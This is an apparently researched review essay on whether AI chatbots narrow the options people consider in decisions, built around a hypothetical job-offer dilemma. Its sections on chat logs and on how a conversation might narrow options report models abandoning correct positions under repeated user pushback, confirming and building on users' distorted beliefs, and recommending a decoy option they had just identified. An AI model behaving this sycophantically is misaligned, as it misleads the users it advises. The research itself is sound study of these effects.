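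Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, examined timing more closely. Each story went through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh instance of GPT-4 Turbo handled each stage. The final dataset contained 427 versions of stories from 333 people and the model. The researchers measured diversity by comparing stories that began from the same prompt, so their results describe how much stories varied across chains of contributors.

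Stories from all-AI chains scored lower for diversity than those from all-human chains (0.19 versus 0.53) but higher for creativity (5.10 versus 4.35 out of 7). Two AI chains given the same prompt produced the same plot, in which a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

The researchers then gave people one role in chains that were otherwise run by AI. The final stories had these diversity scores:

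| Human role | Diversity of final stories |
|---|---|
| Revising | 0.40 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |

All four scores were below the all-human level, and the score for reviewing did not reliably differ from the score for AI alone. The scores for planning and revising did not reliably differ from each other, but planning better combined diversity with high creativity ratings. Stories with human plans and stories with human drafts started out about equally diverse, but later AI stages reduced diversity more in those with human drafts.

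The way the model edited helps explain this. In the all-AI chains, 44% of its contributions were paraphrases, and the model often added detail to existing material. People more often removed parts of a story or changed the role those parts played in the plot. However, revision also made the all-human stories more alike, by 0.11 on the diversity scale between the draft and the final version, so AI is not the only source of convergence.

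Ruth's first message is somewhat like a plan. If the chatbot mostly elaborates on what she types, starting with her five options could help keep them in the conversation, and starting with "Should I take this job?" could keep her to a yes-or-no question. Later, when she only comments on the chatbot's suggestions, she is more like the reviewer, who had little influence on the stories' diversity. The comparison is loose, because Ruth can reject the whole conversation and nobody in the experiment was making a decision of their own.

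### When AI ideas made a group more varied

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. Their 844 volunteers thought of creative uses for objects such as a tyre or a shoe. For each object, a participant ranked example ideas by creativity and then submitted one new idea. In the comparison condition, people had written all the examples. In the other conditions, GPT-3.5 had written a few or many of them, and the researchers varied whether they labelled the AI ideas.

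When participants saw many AI examples, their ideas were more diverse as a group, whether or not the examples were labelled. A few AI examples had a much smaller effect, and only when they were unlabelled. The individual ideas were no more or less creative in any condition.

The comparison group explains much of the difference from the other experiments. In chains of 20 responses, earlier participants' ideas became examples for later participants. With only human examples, people imitated one another and the ideas grew more alike. Diversity fell by about 0.4 points with each response, on a scale where distances are multiplied by 100. In the chains with many AI examples, diversity held steady or rose slightly, apparently because fresh ideas from the model interrupted the imitation.

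In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, by contrast, the comparison group worked alone and had no one to copy. The volunteers in the Ashkinaze experiment also never talked to the model. They saw human ideas mixed with AI ideas from an existing collection, rather than replies to something they had typed. Active use could therefore reduce a group's variety even if passive exposure increases it, as Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest.

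The finding is good evidence that AI ideas don't inevitably make people think alike. If Ruth's friends had spent the evening repeating that she must take the job or leave it, a chatbot might have suggested another option. But each volunteer gave only one idea per object, so this experiment, too, measured how much ideas varied across people.

### Choices made by an AI agent

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, measured both how much people's choices differed from one another's and how varied each person's own choices were. They studied choices rather than creative ideas, but an AI agent made them on its own, without any dialogue with the user.

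The first study used the Facebook pages that 1,000 Americans followed. For each person, the researchers formed 50 pairs of these pages, and GPT-4o picked one page from each pair. It did this both as a generic agent with no information about the person and as a personalised agent with details such as age, gender, ten other pages the person followed and a profile based on their posts. For the human baseline, the researchers picked a page from each pair at random.

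In the second study, 348 people chose 10 to 15 items from each of three catalogues of 150 films, books or podcasts. Agents then chose the same number from the same catalogues. The personalised agent worked from a summary of the person's ChatGPT history. This time the researchers could compare the agents' choices with the person's own.

| Agent | Distinctiveness from other people | Variety of topics within a person | Psychological variety within a person |
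|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, generic | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| Facebook, personalised | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Catalogues, generic | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Catalogues, personalised | +0.74 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.18 |

Each figure is a difference from the human baseline, measured in standard deviations. A choice counted as distinctive if few other people had made it. The researchers calculated variety of topics from how evenly the choices were spread over categories, using the same entropy that underlies the effective number of options. They measured psychological variety by differences between the personalities of the pages' followers in the Facebook study, and by distances between item embeddings in the catalogue study.

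The catalogue results are the clearest evidence in this group that variety within each person's choices and differences between people's choices can move in opposite directions. The generic agent gave each person a more varied selection than they chose for themselves, but it gave different people much the same popular items. The personalised agent's choices were more distinctive than people's own but less psychologically varied. Measuring only the similarity between users would have made the generic agent seem worse in every way.

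The Facebook results are harder to interpret because the baseline was a random draw. Comparing the agent's choices with that baseline shows what the agent left out from pages the person already liked, but not what the person would have picked from each pair. The generic agent also reduced the variety of topics in that study, whereas it increased variety in the catalogues.

Distinctiveness and variety fell further when agents picked items one at a time instead of all together, and also when the personalised agents used people's earlier choices from the same catalogue instead of a general summary. A chatbot that remembers Ruth's earlier preferences and suggests one step at a time resembles these agents in some ways. But Ruth can object to a suggestion, and Matz and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation in which the user makes the final choice may work differently.

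In one part of the catalogue study, people made the choices themselves. ChatGPT sorted the catalogue for some of them, either generically or using their profile, while others saw it in random order. The order made no significant difference to the variety of what people chose. This suggests that putting some options first need not narrow a person's choices while the rest remain available, as all 150 items did here. Ruth's later start, however, had dropped out of the discussion by the time she asked about schools.

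### From a population to one person's options

A short formula shows how far results about a population can reveal what happened to one person. If every person counts equally, the effective number of options in the whole group splits into two factors:

$$D_{\text{pool}} = D_{\text{person}} \times D_{\text{between}}$$

Here $D_{\text{pool}}$ is the effective number when everyone's options are pooled, and $D_{\text{person}}$ is a typical person's effective number (the geometric mean across people). $D_{\text{between}}$ ranges from 1, if everyone divides their attention among the same options in the same way, to the number of people, if no two of them share an option.

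If 100 people with job offers each consider 3 options, and the group as a whole has 30 effective options, $D_{\text{between}}$ is 10. Suppose that after talking to a chatbot each person considers 5 options, but these overlap so much that the group has only 10. The group has then lost two thirds of its variety, even though each person considers two more options than before. Individual narrowing can also leave the group total unchanged. If a typical person falls from 5 options to 2 while $D_{\text{between}}$ rises from 4 to 10, the total stays at 20.

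When each person submits one idea, $D_{\text{person}}$ is 1 by design. The story, toy and tyre experiments could therefore detect only changes in variety between people, however many participants they had. There are fewer results on variety within a person, and they are mixed. Anderson and colleagues found no clear difference from the card deck, and the agents in the catalogue study raised or lowered variety depending on whether they were personalised.

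Similarity between people is also less of a problem in decisions than in creative work. A ninth Build-a-Breeze Castle adds almost nothing to a toy company's list of ideas. But if a hundred people with job offers all learn that they can ask for a later start date, the hundredth benefits as much as the first. If an option suits Ruth, she has no reason to mind that other people are considering it too.

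The greater risk for Ruth is that common suggestions displace options that depend on her own circumstances. A July start suits her because her son has exams until June, but the chatbot doesn't have that information unless she mentions it. The creative tasks could hardly test for this, since most people have no personal circumstances that would make a particular toy made with bricks and fans suit only them.

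The participants didn't have to live with their ideas either. Someone inventing a toy for a survey can reasonably stop at the first good suggestion, while Ruth would have to move her family. Higher stakes might make her search harder, though paying the Oklahoma students for their ideas did not significantly improve their results. Many of the tasks were also much shorter than her hour-long conversation. Kumar's participants had two minutes per object, and Doshi and Hauser's writers could request at most five ideas.

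Most of the models tested are also old now. The main results on stories, toys and tyres come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The catalogue study used GPT-5-mini, which is newer but still well behind current models. The variety of models' suggestions has changed considerably between versions, so an effect measured with GPT-4 could be smaller or larger in the chatbot Ruth uses.

These experiments are therefore a good reason to look for options that users share, but little basis for predicting whether any one person will have fewer. Researchers can calculate both factors from the same answers by asking people with real job offers to list all their options. If $D_{\text{between}}$ is lower among AI users than among people who thought alone, and $D_{\text{person}}$ is the same, the chatbot has made people's options more alike without reducing how many each person considers.

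## What studies of advice, search and chat histories have found

Deciding whether to move to Edinburgh is very different from inventing a toy for a survey. Other researchers have come closer to Ruth's situation by studying the information models give, the questions people type, the effects of discussing a dilemma, and months of chat logs. None of the studies discussed here measured which options a person was considering before and after a long chat, but they can help show where in a conversation narrowing might begin.

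### How varied the information is

If a chatbot gives its users a narrower range of facts than other sources do, they have less to build options from. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured this range for 27 models on 155 topics, such as democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They worked in four steps:

1. They sent each model 200 differently worded requests about each topic, such as a request for an essay.
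2. They had a language model break the replies into separate claims, 70 million in all.
3. They grouped claims with the same meaning, mainly by checking whether each claim implied the other.
4. They calculated the effective number of claims, with the same formula as for the effective number of options.

A fair comparison also needs samples that are equally complete. A few hundred claims may include nearly everything a repetitive model has to offer, while a more varied model would still be producing new ones. Samples of equal size would therefore hide part of the difference. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and they estimate how complete a sample is from its rare items:

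$$V = 1 - \frac{a^2\,(n-1)}{n\,\bigl(2b + a(n-1)\bigr)}$$

Here *n* is the number of claims, *a* is the number of meanings that occur exactly once, and *b* is the number that occur exactly twice. If 100 claims include 20 meanings that occur once and 10 that occur twice, *V* is about 0.80, so the next claim has roughly an 80% chance of repeating a meaning already in the sample. Wright and colleagues trimmed the models' samples to the same *V* before comparing them.

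The benchmark was the top 40 Google results for each topic. These web pages contained an average of 3,110 effective claims per topic, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Search was therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, and the true gap is probably larger because the sample of web pages was less complete than the models' samples.

Models gave more varied answers when they could read passages from web pages first, which added about 657 effective claims to an average of about 940. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, but in most model families newer versions were more varied than older ones. GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 gained the most. The study's newest models date from 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

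These totals describe what a population of users could encounter. Nobody sends 200 requests about one topic, and few people read 40 web pages. Ruth might open two pages and learn less than she would from forty messages with a chatbot. The totals also count claims rather than options, and a hundred facts about rents in Edinburgh may not suggest anything new to do. The study is a good reason to let a chatbot search the web, but it doesn't show whether Ruth's own range of options would be narrower.

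### How people word their questions

The questions people ask also affect what they find. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on subjects such as nuclear energy and bitcoin, then wrote search terms they would use to learn more. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned towards one side, depending on the subject. The terms tended to lean the same way as the person's beliefs, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24).

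The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, when 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had worded the search to confirm what they already believed, and excluding those people hardly changed the result. Most one-sided searches therefore seem unintentional.

Leung and Urminsky tested whether the wording of a search affects beliefs by randomly assigning people to search Google for opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". On all six subjects, beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the phrase, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. In a further check, 251 people saw identical results but thought they came from different phrases. Their beliefs didn't differ, so the results, rather than the phrase itself, changed people's minds.

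People may not notice when results are one-sided. In another experiment, 674 people typed their own search about a food or drink, but the search engine secretly returned results about either its health benefits or its health risks. Those who saw the benefits ended up with a more favourable view, but both groups found the results similarly useful and relevant.

In the experiment closest to Ruth's chat, Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people ChatGPT's reply to one of two opposite questions. The replies acknowledged the other side, but people's beliefs about gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy still differed by about half a standard deviation depending on which reply they read. A chatbot can therefore mention an alternative and still leave the reader favoring the answer the question suggested. The model was GPT-3.5, and current models may give more balanced replies.

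Prompting people to correct for their own narrow searches had limited success. Changing the search engine or chatbot to give broader answers did encourage people to update their beliefs, even though they could have read only the parts they agreed with. This suggests that on subjects such as caffeine, people miss opposing evidence largely because they don't ask for it. They may be less open-minded about a decision they have already partly made.

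Ruth's question, "Should I take this job?", is narrow because it allows only two answers, not because it leans towards one. Leung and Urminsky measured where people stood between two opposite views, so their results don't show whether a broader reply would bring back a third possibility, such as the later start.

People also ask fewer questions when a language model answers them. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked participants to imagine running a delivery business and make five choices, each between two SUVs. The better vehicle had more cargo space for its length. Some participants used a conventional search engine and others a search tool based on GPT-3.5. The AI group finished faster, made fewer but more complex queries, and was more satisfied.

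A typical web searcher looks up one measurement of one car at a time, whereas someone with the AI tool can ask directly which car has the better ratio. The tool's users chose about as accurately as the web searchers when it was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. For the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for example, it tended to give the cargo space with the seats up instead of down. In a second experiment, colour-coding the doubtful figures helped people catch such errors.

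Fewer queries may also mean fewer chances to find something unexpected. Ruth might find a page about working partly from home if she searched the web for hospital pharmacists' contracts, but probably not if she asked a chatbot to compare accepting with declining. The experiment didn't test this, because the researchers chose both cars and participants couldn't add a third. The AI tool also treated every query separately, so nobody had a conversation with it.

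### Talking through a dilemma

A conversation can change what someone cares about, at least briefly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. One dilemma, much like Ruth's, was whether to take a better-paid job in another city when your partner prefers your current city.

Each participant completed three rounds, each time reading a different dilemma, writing advice and answering a questionnaire about their own values. In the second round, before writing, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. Rahman and colleagues told the models to act as thinking partners and not to recommend an action or promote any values. The other 50 participants instead read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma. Nobody used AI in the first or third round.

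The questionnaire described people and asked participants to rate, from 1 to 6, how much each one resembled them. The main score was the importance participants gave to personal values, such as success and openness to change, minus the importance they gave to social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. The researchers first subtracted each participant's average rating from their individual ratings, so that people who rated everything highly didn't distort the comparison.

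People who talked to an AI shifted more towards personal values than those who read the fixed text, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These are small to medium effects (0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations). Most of the shift came from participants giving more weight to their own success, and they didn't report caring much less about other people.

By the end of the third round, which took about six minutes, the differences from the fixed-text group had shrunk to almost zero. The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot told to change people's moral judgements changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

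It isn't clear what caused the shift. People who chatted spent about four minutes longer on the second round than those who read the text, so they may have shifted because they thought about the dilemma for longer. The fixed text also only restated considerations already in the dilemma, whereas a model in conversation could raise new ones. Participants' opinions of the AI didn't reliably predict how much they shifted, so asking users whether they liked a chatbot won't reliably show whether it influenced them.

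Rahman and colleagues also measured how much the sentences in each person's advice differed in meaning. The sentences were more alike after a chat than after the fixed text, though the difference was statistically reliable only for ChatGPT and was gone by the next round. This result comes closest of any here to showing that a chat narrowed an individual's thinking. But the score is the average distance between pairs of sentences, which can fall without any idea disappearing. For example, someone who wrote two sentences about money instead of one would score lower even if the rest of the advice stayed the same.

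Participants' advice also contained words and ideas from their chats. It was more similar to their own conversation than to another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. But different participants' advice didn't become detectably more alike. A study that measured only homogenization would have missed the chats' influence on individual participants.

If the same thing happened to Ruth, she might care more about her career and less about her son's exams for a few minutes after the chat. Asking for a later start would then seem less worthwhile. This could matter if she replied to the hospital that evening, but she has ten days. Her chat was also much longer than those in the experiment, and she is deciding for herself and her son. The experiment can't show whether those differences would make the effect larger or smaller.

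### What chat logs show

Companies and researchers have records of millions of real conversations, including some that cover months of the same user's activity. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They used a language model to label each conversation with one of nine purposes, such as summarising a text or looking up a fact, and one of thirty subjects. They then split each person's active days into four equal periods and counted the different purposes and subjects in each.

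Both counts fell by roughly 10–30% between the first period and the last. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, people with low or moderate activity instead used the models for more purposes and subjects over time, while the most active users didn't change significantly. The WildChat result is less reliable because the data identify people only by a scrambled version of their internet address. WildChat also has an unusually large share of expert users.

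The Copilot result suggests that people settle into a few uses for a chatbot, but it is weak evidence about how many options they consider when making a decision. Someone who uses Copilot for only one of the nine purposes, such as gathering information, could still consider six options each time.

Hicke and Tomlinson also found that the behavior of Copilot's users as a group changed considerably over the six months, mostly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. Individual users changed little. Researchers could therefore easily blame the chatbot for a month-to-month drop in the average number of options per conversation when the real cause was a change in who was using it.

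Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, took the opening messages of about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 WildChat users and separated each task from the wording around it, such as "can you" or "please". Regular users settled on two to four ways of wording their requests within about five conversations, but their tasks kept diversifying, with roughly two new kinds for every three conversations. When the researchers shuffled the order of each person's conversations, the trend towards similar wording largely disappeared, so it wasn't just a result of having more messages to compare.

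One of the words Zhu and colleagues tracked was "should". People who used it in their first five conversations used it in 14% of later ones, compared with 0.6% for everyone else. Someone who asks "Should I take this job?" may be likely to phrase their next decision the same way. However, only 54 people used the word early on, and it also appears in instructions such as "the essay should be short". Part of the pattern is personal style, since people who used the letter "b" early on were also about twice as likely to use it later. The association remained after Zhu and colleagues allowed for differences between users, but they acknowledge that they can't show from their data that early habits cause later ones.

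A third set of logs has more to do with personal decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over actions that ought to reflect their own values. One Claude model screened the conversations, and another rated the relevant ones from "none" to "severe".

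Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle contained a moderate or severe case of any kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" rating would pass when a person had chosen "mild".

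In the moderate and severe cases where Claude took over actions, people often asked what they should do and then accepted a complete script. The risk usually stayed level during these conversations, but it grew in a substantial number of them. It usually grew in conversations that distorted someone's beliefs, as the person asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. Long conversations therefore don't always become steadily riskier. Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than to others, so high ratings aren't evidence that a conversation left someone's judgement intact.

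Handing over a decision is different from narrowing the options considered. Ruth could think carefully about five options and then let Claude choose, or she could forget three of them and choose for herself. Sharma and colleagues' ratings would detect the first case but might not detect the second.

### Why logs can't show a consideration set

Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. They found that 0.048% of conversations showed signs that the user had actually adopted distorted beliefs, and 0.018% showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell Claude.

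Narrowing is even harder to see, because a chat log doesn't show which options the user was considering before the first message or after the last. Suppose a transcript mentions only accepting and declining a job. The chat may have narrowed the user's options from five to two. It may have changed nothing, if she still has all five in mind but needed help with only two. Or it may have broadened them, if she was certain she would accept until the chat made her consider declining. Collecting more transcripts wouldn't help, because each could be just as ambiguous.

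Even if logs did record everything people considered, they have no comparison group, so they couldn't show that the chatbot caused a change.

### How a conversation might narrow options

#### Learning more about the user

A chatbot gets more information about its user as a conversation goes on, which may make it more agreeable. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested this on nine models. They sent each model the same message with and without a description of an invented user, with details such as age, job and personality. A language model then compared the two replies. The table gives the average share of comparisons in which the reply to the described user scored higher, so 50% means the description made no difference.

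| Type of message | More emotional validation | More hedging | More accepting of the user's framing or position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for personal advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | 26.8% |
| Question about whether the user was in the wrong | 63.8% | 68.3% | 50.9% |
| Opinion in a debate | – | – | 70.4% |

The models' responses were warmer and more tentative when they had personal details about the user. In debates, the models also became more open to the user's position. But when the user wanted personal advice, as Ruth did, the models were more likely to question the framing. For conversations like hers, this study is evidence against the idea that personal details make a model accept a narrow question.

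The result may not carry over to a long chat. The descriptions were random and arrived all at once, whereas Ruth's details would come out gradually and concern her decision. The advice requests without a description contained only a question, which gave the models little to base a challenge on. If Ruth mentions that her son has exams until June, that detail could equally help a chatbot suggest a later start.

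#### Giving in to repetition

Models also tend to change their position when someone keeps arguing against it. Kelley and Riedl had one copy of a model defend a position while another argued against it for ten rounds. The defender was allowed to reconsider, and it became more likely to switch sides with each round. A description of the opponent made no reliable difference, but arguments based on the opponent's supposed personal experience made switching more likely.

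They found much the same when the model had to protect a user's long-term goal against a conflicting short-term preference. Ruth might want to settle her son well, but prefer tonight to say yes and stop thinking about it. If she keeps returning to that preference, the chatbot may stop mentioning the later start. However, both sides of these arguments were models, and a real user may not push for ten rounds.

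In *Stop Listening to Me!*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models medical questions and suggested only wrong answers, one at a time, so the models should have stuck to "none of the above". On one set of exam questions, they were correct 32 percentage points less often on average than when they saw all the choices at once. The drop was 16 points when the models had a correct answer to defend.

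The difference was particularly large for GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model in the study. On a set of real clinical cases, it lost about 2 points when defending a correct answer and about 30 when defending "none of the above". Many models also abandoned "none of the above" about as often when the suggested answer was wrong as when it was right.

Even a small tendency to give way adds up over a long conversation. A model with a 10% chance of giving way each time the user pushed would hold its position through ten pushes only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A chatbot that starts by telling Ruth not to treat the offer as a yes-or-no choice might similarly drop that advice. The comparison with medical questions is loose, because they have correct answers and Ruth's decision may not.

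A model that readily goes along with the user could also broaden a conversation. If Ruth mentions the later start again, the chatbot will probably discuss it. Whether going along with her narrows her options depends on what she keeps bringing up.

#### Feeding the framing back

A narrow question could also reinforce itself if the model answers it as worded and the user repeats the model's wording in the next message. Separate studies support each step. Leung and Urminsky found that people's beliefs influence their search terms, and that one-sided questions to ChatGPT lead to different beliefs. Rahman and colleagues found that people reuse words and ideas from a chat in their own writing.

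The first step in the loop, from beliefs to search terms, is the weakest. In Leung and Urminsky's studies, people's beliefs explained only about 2–12% of the variation in the direction of their search terms, so many people's searches don't simply reflect their views. The later steps may be stronger, but the evidence for them comes from different people doing different tasks. To test the whole loop, researchers could randomly assign people with real job offers to open a long chat with either a yes-or-no question or a broader one. They could then check whether the yes-or-no group's later messages stay within that question and whether that group lists fewer options at the end.

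## Getting a model to reopen a framing with questions and prompts

If a yes-or-no question tends to produce yes-or-no answers, one remedy is to change how the chatbot replies. Developers can do this through its instructions, and users through their prompts, without retraining the model. Most experiments on these changes have used invented products or textbook dilemmas. Such experiments can show which kinds of reply widen the range of people's ideas, but not whether Ruth would go back to the later start.

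### Questions, suggestions and rewriting

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel made the most direct comparison in *Partnering with Generative AI*. They asked 486 people in Britain to think of a new use for a car's cameras, sensors, lights or other features, in one of five conditions:

- **Questions:** GPT-4.1 gave a short fact about the feature, then an analogy from another field, and asked each time how it might inspire a different idea. The person wrote the alternatives, chose one, and answered further questions about who would use it and why.
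- **Suggestions:** The model offered three ready-made alternatives, then three ways to make the idea more useful. The person did the revising.
- **Rewriting:** The person typed an idea of up to ten words, and the model turned it into a fuller, more original one.
- **Plain chatbot:** People used the same model without special instructions.
- **No AI:** People worked alone.

Four employees of a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the ideas. Diversity was the distance between each idea's embedding and the average embedding of the other ideas in the same condition, so it measured differences between people.

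A second experiment asked 640 people to propose a product that British students might buy for under £40, and students rated the results. It added a sixth condition, in which the model wrote complete alternatives over two rounds and the person picked from them. The table gives the main differences, in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Car features | Student products |
|---|---|---|
| Quality: questions vs no AI | 0.36 | 0.49 |
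| Quality: suggestions vs no AI | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Quality: one-step rewriting vs no AI | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Quality: plain chatbot vs no AI | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Diversity: questions vs one-step rewriting | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Diversity: suggestions vs one-step rewriting | 0.27 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Diversity: questions vs plain chatbot | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.48 |
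| Sense of ownership: questions vs one-step rewriting | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Rewriting by AI improved people's ideas but made the ideas more alike, while questions improved them without reducing their diversity. In the first experiment, the average diversity score was 0.309 with rewriting, 0.343 without AI and 0.379 with questions.

The case for questions is weaker when they are compared with the other conditions. The plain chatbot produced equally diverse ideas about cars and more diverse ideas about student products. The researchers tested only whether questions did better, but a gap of 0.48 in the other direction is unlikely to be chance. Some of the plain chatbot's variety may have come from people straying from the task, and its ideas were no better than unaided ones. Questions also had no reliable diversity advantage over rewriting in two rounds (0.14).

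The effect of suggestions on diversity depended on the task. People who received suggestions produced less diverse ideas about cars than people who used the plain chatbot (−0.49), but their ideas for student products were far more diverse than those from either kind of rewriting. Maier and colleagues think that inventing a product for students requires people to notice a real need, so they use suggestions as inspiration instead of copying them. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it should be tested separately.

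One exploratory analysis tracked individuals by comparing each person's first and final ideas about cars with the average of everyone's first ideas in the same condition. Questions moved people's ideas away from that average (+0.07), while suggestions (−0.03) and rewriting (−0.09) moved them closer. But the score measures how unusual one idea became, and a person's idea can become more unusual while they consider fewer alternatives.

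The conversations suggest why questions helped. In a sample of 20 per condition, when the model rewrote people's ideas, 90% accepted its version. When it asked questions, 60% developed their idea substantially and the other 40% also added something new. One person had proposed using car cameras for video calls. The model's question mentioned that the cameras work in low light, and the person used that fact to suggest detecting threats with them. For Ruth, the model might similarly pair a fact with a question: "Employers can sometimes move a start date. How would that change what you're deciding?"

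### Reflective questions and decision biases

*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a larger test by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public policy. The test covered 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group had no AI, a second could consult a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to message the chatbot at least once before answering. A fourth group had to message a version instructed to ask questions, such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?", instead of giving answers.

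Compulsory advice reduced three biases. In one scenario, a club has booked a hotel room for a meeting when a better room becomes available for free. Without AI, people were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel if they had paid a large fee than if they had paid a small deposit. With advice, the gap was 16 points. Advice also reduced people's tendency to abandon the more reliable taxi route after one bad journey, from 32 points to 10. It greatly reduced the influence of a random number on guesses about how many babies are born each day.

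The reflective version had no reliable effect on any of these. Its only significant effect was making people more consistent across two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must cause one death to prevent five. We can't conclude much about Ruth's case from these results, because the hotel, taxi and birth questions have better and worse answers that a chatbot can supply. Participants also chose from fixed options, so the trial couldn't measure whether a question helped them think of others. Dropout was so uneven that some of the trial's effects could shrink substantially or reverse under worst-case assumptions.

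The advice made one bias worse. People chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive bundle that included print. Half also saw a decoy, which was print alone at the same price as the bundle. The decoy reduced the share choosing the cheap subscription by about 10 percentage points without AI and by about 30 with compulsory advice. A model can correctly describe a misleading framing and still reason within it. In user tests, the chatbot sometimes identified the decoy and explained that it pushes people towards the bundle, then recommended the bundle.

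### Getting more varied ideas out of the model

A chatbot can hardly reopen a decision if it keeps suggesting the same few ideas. *Examining and Addressing Barriers to Diversity in LLM-Generated Ideas* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) compared 99 people with 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o. Each produced ten ideas for fitness products. The researchers classified each idea by type of fitness, psychological need and product form, giving 810 possible combinations.

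The people covered 206 combinations and the model covered 88. Yet ten ideas from a single model session were about as varied as ten from a single person, covering 8.7 combinations compared with 8.4. The model mostly repeated the same combinations across sessions. Starting each session with a different person's first idea did not change the variety of the ideas that followed. By analogy, if Ruth opens with an unusual option, the chatbot may still follow it with its usual ones.

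Two kinds of prompt did help. One gave each session an ordinary persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The other had the model list ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different, and only then write full descriptions. With both prompts, 83 sessions covered 248 combinations, 26% more than the 197 covered by 83 people. Listing and revising did not help people, who covered 193 combinations when they tried it.

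For someone using one chat, the best prompt may not be the combined one. Deng and colleagues also measured how many new categories each further idea added within a session:

| Prompt | New categories per idea |
|---|---|
| No special prompt | 1.01 |
| Ordinary persona | 0.88 |
| List, then revise | 1.36 |
| Both | 1.09 |

Personas made sessions differ from one another but narrowed the range of ideas within each one. So Ruth would probably do better to ask for ten short options, have the model replace any that are essentially the same, and only then ask for details. She could use personas in separate chats, for example by asking how a pharmacist who had turned down a similar move might see the offer. The study didn't rate the quality of the ideas, so some of the additional ones may be worthless. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may need less prompting to produce varied ideas.

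Another approach is to show users which answers are common. Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, built an interface that has a small open model answer the same request 12 times, turns the answers into embeddings and draws them on a map. A "Yellow Zone" marks where they cluster. A slider then moves new answers away from the cluster by changing the score of each possible next word or part of a word:

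$$\text{new score} = \ell_{\text{large}} - \lambda\,\ell_{\text{small}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{large}}$ and $\ell_{\text{small}}$ are the scores from a larger and a smaller model, and λ is the slider setting. Words that score highly in both models become less likely to be chosen. The program also penalises stock phrases, and it blocks words that are very unlikely under the larger model because the text became gibberish without this block.

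At a strong setting, answers were 85% to 167% further from the centre of the usual answers, depending on the task. Part of that distance may reflect new wording rather than new ideas. Sixteen regular AI users rated these answers more useful than ordinary ones (3.6 against 3.1 out of 5). Before hearing an explanation of the map, only four of the 16 understood that its Yellow Zone marked common answers, and six thought it marked the best ones.

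That mistake could easily narrow someone's options. If Ruth saw 11 of 12 answers treat her offer as a yes-or-no choice, she might take their agreement as a reason to do the same. Khan and Wester recommend labels that distinguish "common" from "good". Users of ordinary chatbots can't adjust word scores, but they can ask the same question in several new chats and look for suggestions that appear only once.

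### Whether models can find a new framing

The options on a varied list may all still answer the original question. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can go beyond that question in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* They collected 307 moral dilemmas with two options each, then added a compromise and a reframing to each dilemma. A compromise keeps an important aim from each side under a clear rule. A reframing introduces a new principle, an overlooked person, or a different time span or institution. In Ruth's case, accepting only if the hospital will wait until July would be a compromise. Asking what kind of work she wants to be doing when her son leaves school would begin to reframe the choice.

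People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, with the researchers removing unsuitable ones. Five people and 15 models then chose among the four options for each dilemma.

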